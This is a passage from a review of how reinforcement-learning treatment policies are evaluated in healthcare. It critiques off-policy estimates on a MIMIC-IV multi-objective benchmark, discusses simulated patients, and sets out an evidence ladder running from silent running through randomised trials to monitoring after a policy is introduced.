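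Boominathan and colleagues also trained policies that left some decisions to the doctor. As the share left to doctors rose from 45% to 85%, the policy's advantage on the remaining cases grew from 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points for resistant infections. This suggests using a policy cautiously, offering advice only where doctors are most likely to make an ineffective choice.

Few other treatments can be tested this directly. Although a laboratory can expose bacteria to four antibiotics, an intensive-care patient can receive only one sequence of treatments. Even for urinary infections, the laboratory result shows whether the bacteria resist a drug, not whether the patient recovered or had side effects.

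### Choosing a trade-off in intensive care

*Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) compares three methods whose policies accept objective weights as an input with three that learn a single fixed policy. It uses MIMIC-IV records, with survival and a shorter stay as the objectives. The table shows the estimated values when all the weight is on survival.

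| Method | Weighted importance sampling | Width of its confidence interval | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model with adjustable weights | 0.913 | 0.621 | 0.529 |
| Conditioned Q-learning, adjustable weights | 0.707 | 0.918 | 0.352 |
| Adaptive Q-learning, adjustable weights | 0.760 | 0.889 | 0.325 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.045 | 0.824 | 0.529 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.883 | 0.005 | 0.502 |
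| Double deep Q-learning | 0.664 | 0.002 | 0.574 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that the sequence model is the most promising, but the two estimators give different rankings. Importance sampling puts the sequence model first and double deep Q-learning fifth, while fitted Q-evaluation puts double deep Q-learning first. The sequence model and behavioural cloning have the same value under fitted Q-evaluation but very different values under importance sampling.

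The estimates may be unreliable despite their narrow intervals. Under importance sampling, conservative Q-learning scores 0.883 for every weighting of the objectives. A fixed policy can do this only if its values for survival and length of stay are identical, yet fitted Q-evaluation estimates them at 0.502 and 0.590. A few patients may have had nearly all the importance weight, but the paper does not report effective sample sizes. The comparison shows that adjustable policies can be trained, but not that any of them would improve survival.

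### Simulated patients

A simulator lets researchers test a policy on any number of simulated patients and record how it performs on every objective. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MedGym, a set of simulated treatment problems in which researchers can vary the timing of decisions and how far treatment is tailored to the patient. In its experiments, these choices materially affected the conclusions about which policies worked.

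Simulation is good at finding failures, such as dangerous doses for patients with failing kidneys, without putting real patients at risk. A good result is weaker evidence than a failure, especially if the simulator was built from the same records as the policy. *Medical world models* (2026) warns that a learned simulator can amplify bias in the data. For example, if sicker patients received higher doses, the simulator may learn that high doses cause death, and a policy that undertreats patients will then do well in the simulation.

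### Silent running and trials

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, arranges the evidence for a policy in six stages:

| Stage | Question |
|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the states, actions and rewards make clinical sense? |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? |
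| Prospective study | Does the policy help in real clinical work? |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after introduction? |

Off-policy evaluation belongs to the third stage. Zhao finds many studies at the early stages and few prospective evaluations, and proposes that researchers report the highest stage each study has reached. For a policy with a recovered reward, the stress tests should include varying the reward weights within the range consistent with the demonstrations.

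In silent running, the policy makes recommendations for current patients, but clinicians do not see its recommendations. This reveals practical faults that may not appear in old records, such as laboratory results that arrive too late for the decision. It also shows how often the policy recommends something unusual, and doctors can review those cases before anyone acts on them. But the patients still receive the treatment their clinicians choose, so silent running cannot directly show what would have happened under the policy.

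The next step is to show the policy's recommendations to clinicians, who can reject them. This tests the combined decisions of the clinicians and the policy. Clinicians might ignore good advice, or trust bad advice because a computer produced it. Zhao recommends recording when clinicians override the policy and how they respond to its advice, and keeping absolute safety rules separate from the reward.

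A randomised trial removes the main source of confounding, because chance decides which patients or hospital units are assigned to the policy, but it may need many patients. If 21% of patients die under usual care, as in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, the trial needs about 6,300 patients in each group to detect a fall to 19% with 80% power. It should report benefits and harms separately, for the same reason that an evaluation on past records should.

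A search of preprints from 2024 onwards found no prospective test of a policy whose reward came from demonstrations. The search did not cover medical journals or trial registries, so such a test may exist. The clinical studies of inferred rewards described earlier all evaluated their policies on past records or simulated patients.

A hospital that introduces a policy also has to keep checking it as patients, staff and treatments change. Zhao recommends monitoring outcomes, overrides and the pattern of treatments, and having a plan to withdraw the policy if they deteriorate. Once clinicians start following the policy's recommendations, new records become harder to use as demonstrations. Refitting the reward to those records would partly recover the policy's own weights, which an analyst could mistake for new evidence of what clinicians want.
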